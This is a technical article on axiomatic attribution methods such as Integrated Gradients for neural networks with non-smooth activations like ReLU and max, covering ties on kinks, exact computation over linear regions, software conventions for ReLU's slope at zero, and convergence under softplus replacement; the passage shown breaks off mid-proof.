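# Axiomatic attribution methods for networks with non-smooth activation functions

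## Attribution axioms, ReLU networks and the role of derivatives

Feature attribution divides a model's output for one input among the features of that input. When a neural network scores a photograph for the label "fireboat", an attribution method gives each pixel a number that represents its share of the score. The number is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Engineers use these numbers to find out why a network misclassifies an image, and doctors can use them to see which part of a scan a machine diagnosis is based on.

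Some attribution methods are derived from a list of principles, or axioms, chosen in advance. Their formulas use derivatives, and so do the proofs that only one method satisfies a given list. But many networks contain components that have no derivative at certain points.

### Baselines and axioms

An input feature's share of a network's output makes sense only relative to a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the observation that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline is an input that represents the cause's absence, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. Let F be the network restricted to a single output, such as the score of one class, and let x = (x1, …, xn) be the input and x′ the baseline. The quantity to divide among the features is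 then F(x) − F(x′).

The choice of baseline changes the attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies small classifiers whose inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal state as a long list of features, few of them active at any time. Here, about 87% of the values are zero. With a zero baseline, a method that multiplies a gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline assigns zero attribution to every inactive feature, even where its inactivity mattered. The paper therefore uses the mean of 100 training examples as its baseline.

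An attribution method's output cannot be checked against a known correct answer. When an attribution map highlights an odd part of an image, either the network or the method may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that reliably separates the method's errors from the network's. A common test removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far the score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered images are unlike anything in the training data.

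Attribution methods disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5. They prefer to compare methods by axioms because a statement such as "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem, valid for any dataset or architecture. This needs qualification for ReLU networks because the theorem has conditions on derivatives, and whether they hold depends on the architecture.

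The table gives the five axioms that recur most often, with Aᵢ(x, x′, F) for the attribution of feature i.

| Axiom | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | Σᵢ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′) | If the score rises from 1 to 7, the shares sum to 6 |
| Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero | F constant in xᵢ ⇒ Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0 | For F(x1, x2) = x1², feature x2 gets 0 |
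| Linearity: a weighted sum of networks gets the weighted sum of their attributions | A(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A(x, x′, F) + b·A(x, x′, G) | A feature with share 4 in F and 2 in G gets 3 in their average |
| Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | F(z) = G(z) for all z ⇒ A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G) | (x1 + x2)² and x1² + 2·x1·x2 + x2² get the same shares |
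| Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values, in the input and in the baseline, get equal shares | F(x1, x2) = F(x2, x1) everywhere, x1 = x2, x′1 = x′2 ⇒ A1 = A2 | For sigmoid(x1 + x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both features get the same |

These requirements are mild, but well-known methods fail them. The simplest candidate multiplies each feature by the gradient at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on a network with one feature and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at the input is therefore zero, so the feature receives zero attribution, which violates completeness.

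DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which carry the output score backwards through the layers, avoid this fault by using finite differences from the baseline instead of gradients. But finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule, so both methods fail implementation invariance. Their attributions depend on the intermediate steps a network uses to compute its function.

### Path methods and Integrated Gradients

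Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients all the way from baseline to input:

IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves along the straight line from baseline to input. The integral averages the slope of F in direction i over that line, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the change in feature i from baseline to input. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

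For F(x1, x2) = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the Integrated Gradients (IG) path is at (2t, 3t) at time t. The derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which equals 3t on the path. Its integral is 3/2, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 3. For x2, the derivative is 2t, the integral is 1 and the distance is 3, so the attribution is also 3. The attributions sum to 6, the change in output. For x1²·x2 at the same input and baseline, IG gives 8 and 4. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) derives the general rule that, with a zero baseline, IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents.

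A path method does the same along any curve γ from baseline to input:

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

The attributions depend on the path. Suppose that the path for x1·x2 first moves x1 from 0 to 2 and then x2 from 0 to 3. While x1 moves, x2 is zero, so the slope in x1 is zero and the attribution to x1 is 0. The attribution to x2 is then the full 6. The opposite order attributes all 6 to x1. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, which here attributes 3 to each input, as IG does.

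IG and the Shapley value give different attributions for min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x1 is the smaller argument, so IG credits it with the whole change of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

Every path method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance on smooth functions. Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. The integrands of all features sum to the rate at which F changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives F(x) − F(x′). Not every path method satisfies symmetry. For F = x1·x2 with input (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0), the path that changes x1 first attributes 0 to x1 and 4 to x2, although the features are interchangeable and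 have equal values. The straight-line path changes both together and attributes 2 to each.

### ReLU, max and kinks

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its derivative is 1 for z > 0 and 0 for z < 0. At z = 0 the left and right slopes differ, so no derivative exists. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that implementations often use 0 there.

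The maximum of two numbers can be computed with one ReLU, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. If a is larger, the right-hand side is a − b + b = a; otherwise the ReLU is zero and b remains. Nesting this formula gives the maximum of more than two numbers, as used in the pooling layers of image networks. A theory that applies to ReLU therefore also covers max.

A network of linear layers with ReLU or max is piecewise linear, because fixing which ReLUs are active leaves a chain of linear maps. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses this form, splitting the input space into regions and writing the network in each region P as a_P · x + b_P, where the coefficient vector a_P and the constant b_P depend on the region. The function has a kink where two pieces with different slopes meet, so it has no gradient there. Inside a region, the gradient is constant and all second derivatives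 are zero, so a Taylor expansion stops after its first-order term. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces this fact through earlier explanation methods.

Such a network is "differentiable almost everywhere", which means that the points without a gradient have measure zero. With two features, these points lie on finitely many lines and line segments, which have no area, so a point drawn at random from the plane falls on one with probability zero. But a path from baseline to input has no area either, so differentiability almost everywhere does not guarantee that the network has gradients along the path.

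Lundstrom and Razaviyayn work with a wider class of networks, in which analytic layers alternate with layers that apply ReLU to some components and leave the others unchanged. (An analytic function equals its Taylor series in a neighbourhood of every point.) These networks can include softmax and sigmoid layers as well as ReLU, so they can have nonzero second derivatives between the kinks.

Two functions of two features are small enough for calculation by hand. Both take the baseline (0, 0).

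- max(x1, x2) has gradient (1, 0) where x1 is larger and (0, 1) where x2 is larger. Its kink is the diagonal x1 = x2, which runs through the baseline.
- ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is zero until the features sum to 1 and has gradient (1, 1) beyond that. Its kink is the line x1 + x2 = 1, which misses the baseline.

Both functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input (1, 1). Both are symmetric, so completeness and symmetry are enough to give each feature an attribution of 1/2. The straight path from the baseline to the input crosses the kink of the second function once, halfway along. For max, the entire path lies on the kink, so the gradient in the IG formula is undefined everywhere along it.

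### Which networks have kinks today

Most large language models now use smooth activation functions. The original transformer used ReLU, while BERT and GPT-2 used GELU, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts. GELU is defined as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both GELU and the similar SiLU(z) = z/(1 + exp(−z)) resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common gated design is now SwiGLU, which multiplies the SiLU of one linear map of the input by a second linear map of the input.

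*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) checked 18 models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, found GELU, SiLU or a gated version of them in every one, and proved that these functions are analytic. The check covers only the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and a model can use ReLU elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses it for speed in the "lightning indexer", a small module that scores earlier tokens so that attention reads only the highest-scoring ones. *MLIPS* (2026) writes the score as a weighted sum of ReLUs over query heads, with 64 heads in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Selecting tokens by score breaks smoothness more severely than a ReLU's kink does, because the network's output can jump when one token displaces another from the selected set. A function with jumps falls outside the class that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat.

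Squared ReLU, ReLU(z)², is also still in use. NVIDIA uses it in the mixture-of-experts layers of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a model with 31.6 billion parameters. Its first derivative, 2·ReLU(z), exists everywhere and is continuous, so the gradient poses no difficulty for IG, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at zero. It is unclear whether squared ReLU will remain in use. *Training nGPT* (2026) reports a training loss about 1% lower with SwiGLU than with squared ReLU, a gap that grew with the compute budget, and recommends SwiGLU for its own architecture.

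Image models are more mixed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses six networks in its main experiments. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, ResNet101 is piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks. Small classifiers trained on top of larger models, like the one with the sparse-autoencoder features, are often still two linear layers with a ReLU between them.

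### Softplus and the three uses of derivatives

For networks that do have kinks, the usual smooth stand-in for ReLU is softplus:

s_β(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz))/β

Softplus follows ReLU more closely as its sharpness β increases. The gap is widest at z = 0, where softplus equals ln(2)/β (about 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.069 for β = 10). Softplus replacement means swapping every ReLU in a trained network for softplus, without retraining, before computing the explanation. This slightly changes the function the network computes, so the attribution is, strictly speaking, of a different function.

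The first derivative of softplus is the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero, where ReLU's derivative is undefined. The second derivative is a bump that peaks at zero with height β/4. The area under the bump is always 1, because the slope rises by 1 in total, so a larger β makes it taller and narrower. At β = 10 the peak is 2.5 and the width at half height is about 0.35; at β = 100 they are 25 and about 0.035. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives the same bound on the second derivative in terms of θ = 1/β, and contrasts it with ReLU, whose second derivative exists only as an infinitely thin spike at zero.

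The axiomatic theory uses derivatives in three places. Path methods integrate a gradient, so the gradient has to exist almost everywhere on the path. Proofs that a set of axioms determines a unique method start with smooth functions, usually analytic ones, and need a further argument to cover non-smooth networks. Interaction methods, which credit part of the output to two or more features jointly, often use second derivatives, which are zero wherever they exist in a piecewise-linear network.

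## Integrated Gradients on ReLU networks: when the integral exists

IG needs partial derivatives along the path from the baseline x′ to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the IG attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′) if F is "differentiable almost everywhere". In a footnote, they specify that F must be continuous everywhere and that the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous must form a set of measure zero. They add that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators satisfy this condition.

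ReLU networks are differentiable almost everywhere, but this doesn't guarantee that the integral exists, because the path can lie entirely within the set of measure zero where derivatives are missing. For the integral to exist, the values of the path parameter t between 0 and 1 at which a derivative is missing must have total length zero.

### Paths that run inside a kink

The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink of the function max(x1, x2). At every point (t, t), the slope in x1 is 1 when x1 increases and 0 when it decreases, so the partial derivative with respect to x1 does not exist. The same holds for x2, so neither IG integral has a defined integrand anywhere on the path. The output still rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the formula does not divide this change between the features.

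*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) states the missing condition when it extends a theorem about path methods to networks with ReLU and max. The paper requires the network to be analytic at almost every point along the path, which rules out a path along the diagonal x = y of max(x, y).

For a fixed baseline, almost no inputs produce ties. In a piecewise-linear network, the points at which ReLUs switch on or off lie on finitely many hyperplanes (lines, if there are two features). If a straight path stays in one of these hyperplanes for any stretch, however short, the whole path lies in it, including the baseline and the input. So if none of the hyperplanes contains the baseline, no input produces a tie. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has no ties with baseline (0, 0), because its kink doesn't pass through that point. If some of the hyperplanes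 do contain the baseline, only inputs on those hyperplanes can produce ties, and these inputs have measure zero.

Unlike random points, real images can contain uniform patches. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it produces equal outputs at neighbouring positions inside a uniformly white patch. With a black baseline, the patch stays uniform along the whole path, so a max-pooling layer that compares those positions always receives equal arguments. Many switching hyperplanes also pass through the baseline if it is zero and the layers have no constant term.

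The slope assigned to a ReLU at zero does not affect the attributions if the ReLU depends only on features that have the same value in the input and the baseline, such as black pixels in an image explained against a black baseline. The ReLU's argument is then constant along the path and may be zero throughout, but the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula is zero for each of those features.

### An exact sum over linear regions

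Without a tie, the path crosses finitely many linear regions and the integral reduces to a finite sum. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds the crossing points. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. Let Qᵢ and Rᵢ be the values that unit i of the first ReLU layer receives at the baseline and at the input. The value changes linearly along the path, so it reaches zero at the fraction −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) of the way, if this number lies between 0 and 1.
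2. The algorithm sorts the crossing points of all units. Between two neighbouring points every unit keeps its sign, so the layer acts as a linear map there.
3. Each piece of the path is still a straight segment when it reaches the next layer, and the algorithm divides it further in the same way. At a max-pooling layer, it follows the segment until a different argument becomes the largest.

On each final piece the gradient is constant, so one evaluation at the midpoint is enough. If P₁, P₂, … are the successive division points and Mᵣ is the midpoint between Pᵣ and Pᵣ₊₁, then

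IGᵢ = Σᵣ (Pᵣ₊₁ − Pᵣ)ᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ (Mᵣ)

For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the input to the ReLU at the point (t, t) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 2t − 1, which is zero at t = 1/2. From (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), the gradient is (0, 0), which contributes nothing. From (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and each feature increases by 1/2, so each receives an attribution of 1/2. The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. The kink at t = 1/2 does not affect the result because a single point contributes nothing to an integral.

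Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the division of a line with a toy loan-approval network whose score is ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3), with income in thousands of dollars. For a person who goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50, the argument of the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and passes zero a third of the way along. Only the last two thirds of the line contribute to the integral, and over that stretch age rises by 6.67 and income by 13.33. Multiplying by the slopes −1.7 and 1 gives attributions of −11.33 for age and 13.33 for income, which sum to 2, the rise in the score.

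The number of pieces stays manageable because the path is one-dimensional. With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number grows at most in proportion to dˡ, whereas dividing the full input space can require exponentially many regions. In practice, most units also keep the same sign along the entire path, which reduces the number further.

Exact values let researchers measure the error of the usual approximation, which averages the gradient over m equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing m until the attributions sum approximately to the change in output. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed this advice on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10. They computed attributions for every test image against a black baseline and compared them with exact IG. They then measured how many points an approximation needs to come within 5% of the exact attributions.

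| Network | Mean relative error with the recommended number of points | Linear pieces on the path (average) | Points needed for 5% error, left sum | Points needed for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Big | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The left sum evaluates the gradient at the start of each interval, while the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at its two ends. The trapezoidal rule was better on average, but for every network it did worse than the left sum on some images. The counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points, so they understate how many points difficult images need.

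Errors of 24% to 45% are large for attributions that had passed a completeness check. The check probably missed them because it compares only the sum of the attributions, while a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the approximation attributes too much to one pixel and too little to another, the errors can cancel in the sum. The figures date from 2019 and concern small image classifiers, so they do not give the error for today's networks, but the check has the same weakness at any network size. Exact computation was practical only for small and medium-sized networks. On ImageNet networks, the algorithm took over an hour because of very large max-pooling layers.

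ExactLine does not resolve ties. If a ReLU receives zero at both ends of the path, the crossing formula in step 1 becomes 0/0. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the gradient is constant on each piece "when it is well-defined", and they note that a function can be linear along a segment without being linear in the space around it. For example, max equals t along the diagonal, so the path is a single linear piece, but the gradient does not exist at its midpoint.

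### What software returns at a tie

ReLU has no derivative at zero, but machine-learning libraries still assign it a value there. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, report that the widely used libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set it to 0. Any number from 0 to 1 would be a valid subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the graph of ReLU at the kink and never rises above the graph.

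When the path crosses a kink at one point, the choice of slope there has little effect. Suppose a program approximates IG for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with a left sum of 20 points. At one of them, t = 0.5, the ReLU's input is exactly zero. Each feature's attribution is 9/20 = 0.45 if the program uses slope 0 at that point and 10/20 = 0.5 if it uses slope 1. The difference is the weight of one point, so it shrinks as the number of points grows.

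At a tie, the gradient at every point on the path depends on the convention for the slope at zero, so using more points does not help. The table shows unpublished hand calculations for four small networks with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The last column replaces the usual slope at zero with an arbitrary number s.

| Network | Function it computes | IG with slope 0 at zero | IG with slope s at zero |
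|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 | max(x1, x2) | (0, 1) | (s, 1 − s) |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 | max(x1, x2) | (1, 0) | (1 − s, s) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2 | max(x1, x2) | (0, 1) | (s², 1 − s²) |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2 | x1 | (0, 1) | (2s, 1 − 2s) |

On the diagonal, the input to each ReLU is zero, so if the ReLU's slope there is taken to be 0, the gradient comes only from the term outside the ReLU. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes the whole change in output to x2 for the network ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, but to x1 for the network ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. Both networks compute max(x1, x2) at every input, so implementation invariance fails. Symmetry also fails, because the two features are interchangeable and have equal values but receive attributions of 0 and 1.

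In the last row, the two ReLUs together equal x1 − x2, so adding x2 gives x1. The function does not depend on x2, yet x2 receives the full attribution, which violates the dummy axiom. This happens only when a feature is connected to the output but its effects cancel, because a feature whose outgoing weights are all zero has a computed gradient of zero under any convention. A trained network is unlikely to contain an exact cancellation, so this failure is mainly a theoretical concern, but equal arguments to a max are more common.

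Setting ReLU's slope at zero to s = 1/2, which is also softplus's slope there, gives (1/2, 1/2) for the networks with a single ReLU and (1, 0) for the network that computes x1. But it gives (1/4, 3/4) for ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2, which should match the single-ReLU networks. They match only if s² = s, so s must be 0 or 1, while the network for x1 gets the correct attribution only if s = 1/2. No fixed slope at zero therefore restores implementation invariance.

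The attributions at a tie do not even have to lie between 0 and 1. Bertoin and colleagues observe that ReLU(z) can be written as

ReLU(z) + s·(ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) + z)

The bracket is always zero, so the function is unchanged. But if software assigns each ReLU a slope of 0 at zero, it calculates a derivative of s at z = 0, and s can be any real number. Replacing the ReLU in ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 with this formula and setting s = 5 gives IG attributions of (5, −4) for max(x1, x2) at (1, 1).

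Exact zeros also arise through rounding. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and tested on MNIST whether changing ReLU's slope at zero from 0 to 1 altered the gradient for any example. It did for 40% of the weight sets in 32-bit arithmetic, all of them in 16-bit and none in 64-bit. In theory, the weights for which the slope matters have measure zero, but limited precision rounds values near zero to exactly zero. The experiment concerned gradients with respect to weights, so its percentages do not carry over to attributions, but it shows that exact zeros can occur without any symmetry in the data.

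The consequences are milder for training than for attribution. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) shows that software can return a zero gradient at points that are not critical points of the function in the standard generalised sense. For example, it can return zero at z = 0 for ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which is the straight line z and has slope 1 everywhere. The paper also proves that randomly initialised stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not end up at these artificial critical points. IG has no comparable guarantee, because the user fixes both ends of the path.

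### Why completeness survives

All the attributions in the table sum to 1, for every s. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, prove a general result that explains this. They replace the gradient by a "conservative field" D, which assigns to each point a set of vectors instead of a single one. The name comes from physics, where a force is conservative if it does no net work around a closed loop. Likewise, integrating D along any closed curve must give zero, whichever vector from the set one uses at each point. (The sets must also be nonempty and compact, and D must have a closed graph, so that limits of its vectors at nearby points belong to the set as well.)

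A field with this property obeys a chain rule along curves. If D is a conservative field for F and γ is a path, then for almost every t

d/dt F(γ(t)) = ⟨v, γ′(t)⟩ for every v in D(γ(t))

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding components. The set D(γ(t)) may contain many vectors, but all of them give the same rate of change along the path.

On the diagonal, the subgradients of max have the form (s, 1 − s), and the path's velocity is (1, 1). The inner product of each subgradient with the velocity is s + (1 − s) = 1. Any two of these subgradients differ by a multiple of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the path.

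The general proof uses the same geometry, dividing the input space into finitely many smooth pieces of different dimensions, such as the open regions on either side of a kink and the kink itself. F is smooth when restricted to any one piece. A path can pass through a kink at an angle only at isolated moments, which do not affect the integral. If it stays inside the kink for a while, its velocity points along the kink. The vectors in D can differ only at right angles to the kink, because along it they must all match the ordinary derivative of F restricted to the kink.

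Bolte and Pauwels then show that automatic differentiation, the method software uses to compute gradients, produces a conservative field, because it multiplies the derivatives of elementary functions and a product of conservative derivatives is again conservative. This result covers ReLU with any choice of slope at zero. The ordinary chain rule would not be enough for the proof, because an inner layer can send every input to a point where the next layer has no derivative, leaving the product of derivatives undefined everywhere.

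Applied to the straight line from baseline to input, the chain rule gives

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ ⟨D_F(x′ + t(x − x′)), x − x′⟩ dt

Expanding the inner product shows that the right-hand side is the sum of the IG attributions, computed with the gradient that the software returns. Completeness therefore holds with or without a tie. The theorem covers networks whose elementary functions are locally Lipschitz (their slopes stay bounded near every point) and belong to a broad class that includes ReLU, max, sigmoid and softplus. For these networks, the conclusion of Proposition 1 holds wherever the path runs, provided that IG is defined with the software's gradient.

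However, the chain rule fixes only the sum of the attributions. At a tie, credit can move from one feature to another as long as the total stays the same, so dummy and implementation invariance can fail while completeness holds. A completeness check therefore cannot detect a tie. For max, for example, both (0, 1) and (5, −4) pass the check.

### Attributions that jump with the input

Moving the input slightly off the diagonal removes the tie but makes the attributions depend on the direction of the move. For max with baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1.001) has attributions (0, 1.001), because x2 is larger along the entire path. The input (1.001, 1) has attributions (1.001, 0), so no choice of attribution at (1, 1) makes IG continuous there.

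Lundstrom and colleagues (Theorem 4) use the function |x1 − x2| to show that IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, meaning that no constant K limits the difference between the attributions at any two inputs to K times the distance between them. With baseline (0, 0) and a small ε > 0, IG attributes 1 to x1 at the input (1, 1 − ε) and −1 at (1, 1 + ε). These attributions differ by 2 while the inputs are only 2ε apart, so the ratio, 1/ε, grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

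- For the input (1, 1 + ε/2), x2 is larger along the path, so the function equals x2 − x1 and has gradient (−1, 1). The attributions are (−1, 1 + ε/2).
- For the input (1, 1 − ε/2), x1 is larger, so the gradient is (1, −1) and the attributions are (1, −1 + ε/2).

The two inputs are a distance ε apart and have the same output, ε/2. But the attribution to x1 changes from −1 to 1, a jump of 2 however small ε is. (The printed proof swaps these two signs, which does not affect the size of the jump.) The attributions are also large compared with the output they add up to. At ε = 0.01, the output is 0.005, but one attribution is near −1 and another is near 1.

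Such jumps occur only at ties. If the path to an input meets the kinks at isolated points, then at almost every t it lies inside a linear region. The path to a slightly different input lies inside the same region at that t and has the same gradient. The integrals therefore change only slightly. For inputs with x1 + x2 > 1, the attributions of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) are

(x1·(1 − 1/(x1 + x2)), x2·(1 − 1/(x1 + x2)))

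The attributions are (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1) and about (0.576, 0.524) at (1.1, 1). When the input itself crosses the kink x1 + x2 = 1, they grow gradually from zero.

For networks with a smooth gradient, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that jumps cannot occur. Suppose that the gradient of F is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, that |∂F/∂xᵢ| never exceeds M, and that feature i takes values between aᵢ and bᵢ. Then IGᵢ is Lipschitz continuous in the input with constant at most

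M + |bᵢ − aᵢ|·L/2

The two terms come from two effects of moving the input by a distance r. First, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ changes by at most r, which contributes at most M·r because the average slope is at most M. Second, the path moves, but it still starts from the same baseline, so the old and new paths are t·r apart at time t and their slopes there differ by at most L·t·r. Averaging t from 0 to 1 gives the factor 1/2.

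Softplus has a Lipschitz gradient, so replacing ReLU with softplus turns the jump into a continuous change. But its second derivative peaks at β/4, so L grows with the sharpness β, and the bound allows IG to change faster near a former tie as β increases.

Random baselines are another way to avoid ties. Lundstrom and colleagues also study a version of IG that averages the attributions over baselines X′ drawn from a probability distribution. Completeness then means that the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average of F(X′). If the distribution spreads the baselines continuously over the input space, a tie has probability zero for any given input. For max at (1, 1), suppose both baseline coordinates are independent and uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. Each path then stays on one side of the diagonal until it reaches the input, and the average attributions are (0.45, 0.45). They sum to 0.9, which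 is the output of 1 minus the baselines' average output of 0.1. Lundstrom and colleagues also cite a proposal to draw the baselines from training images, but ties can still occur there because exactly equal pixel values are common in images.

### Activations with jumps

Everything so far assumes that the network's output is continuous, but some activation functions are discontinuous. One example is JumpReLU, which some sparse autoencoders use. With a threshold of 1, it outputs 0 when z ≤ 1 and z when z > 1, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 1.

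With baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second half, so IG is 2 · 1/2 = 1. The output rises by 2, and the difference of 1 is the height of the jump. The derivative is undefined at only one point on the path, so the function is differentiable almost everywhere, as Proposition 1 literally requires. It also satisfies the path condition that rules out ties. The continuity requirement excludes it, but Sundararajan and colleagues state that requirement only in the footnote.

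Continuity alone does not guarantee that IG attributions sum to the change in a function's output. The Cantor function increases continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero everywhere outside a set of measure zero, so its IG attribution is 0 instead of 1. ReLU networks avoid this problem because they are Lipschitz continuous, which rules out both jumps and this kind of increase.

IG also loses attribution at a jump when there are two features. Let y = x1 + x2, and consider y·1[y > 1] and ReLU(y − 1) along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both functions have gradient (0, 0) on the first half of the path and (1, 1) on the second, so IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for both. But y·1[y > 1] rises by 2, while ReLU(y − 1) rises by 1. They differ by the step 1[y > 1], whose gradient is zero wherever it exists, so IG attributes none of the step to either feature. A completeness check reveals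 this error because the attributions for y·1[y > 1] sum to 1 instead of 2, but approximating the integral with more points does not remove it.

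## Replacing ReLU by softplus: convergence of Integrated Gradients

Replacing ReLU with softplus turns a network F into a smooth network F_β, for which IG exists at every input, including inputs that produce a tie in F. These attributions explain F only if they approach F's own attributions as the sharpness β grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that they do, under a condition on the path. They first show that the outputs converge (Lemma 16), then that the gradients converge almost everywhere (Theorem 13), and finally that the attributions converge (Corollary 14). These results are Lemma 3, Theorem 8 and Corollary 1 in their 2023 preprint.

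### Convergence of the output

Lemma 16 concerns uniform convergence: the largest difference between F_β and F anywhere in the input range shrinks to zero. The proof starts with a single unit. For z > 0, taking exp(βz) out of the logarithm gives

ln(1 + exp(βz))/β = z + ln(1 + exp(−βz))/β

For z ≤ 0, ReLU is zero and the whole softplus value is the gap. In both cases softplus exceeds ReLU by

e_β(z) = ln(1 + exp(−β|z|))/β

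The gap is ln(2)/β at z = 0 and shrinks exponentially with the distance from the kink.

The error then passes through the layers. Suppose that the outputs of the first k layers differ by at most E_k between the two networks. The next layer applies an analytic map, usually a linear one, which magnifies this difference by at most some constant C. Softplus does not magnify it further, because its slope never exceeds 1. Using softplus instead of ReLU in this layer adds at most ln(2)/β, so

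E_{k+1} ≤ C·E_k + ln(2)/β

A network has finitely many layers, so the final error is at most a constant times 1/β, which proves the lemma. (The constant C exists only if the layer's inputs stay within a bounded region. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this by calling the output of the earlier layers analytic. With ReLU it generally isn't, but it is continuous on a closed box, which is enough.)

The constant in front of 1/β can be large. For a linear layer, C is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. If C is 50 in every layer, the error bound after three layers is 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 times ln(2)/β, or about 1.8 at β = 1,000. The actual error can be much smaller because positive and negative weights partly cancel. The lemma guarantees convergence as β → ∞ but does not guarantee a particular accuracy at a given β.

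### Convergence of the gradient

Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, sin(nz)/n approaches zero uniformly as n grows, but its slope cos(nz) keeps swinging between −1 and 1. The gradients therefore need a separate proof. By Theorem 13, every network in the class has an open set U that fills the input range except for a set of measure zero. At every point x in U:

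- F equals an analytic function in a neighbourhood of x.
- The gradient of F exists at x.
- The gradient of F_β at x converges to the gradient of F at x as β grows.

The proof again goes layer by layer. Let g(x) be the value that a particular ReLU receives when the network's input is x, and let g_β(x) be the corresponding value in the softplus network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the softplus unit's output is

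∇g_β(x) / (1 + exp(−β·g_β(x)))

The earlier steps of the proof ensure that g_β(x) converges to g(x) and ∇g_β(x) to ∇g(x). What happens next depends on g near x:

- If g(x) > 0, the exponential vanishes and the gradient converges to ∇g(x), as for an active ReLU.
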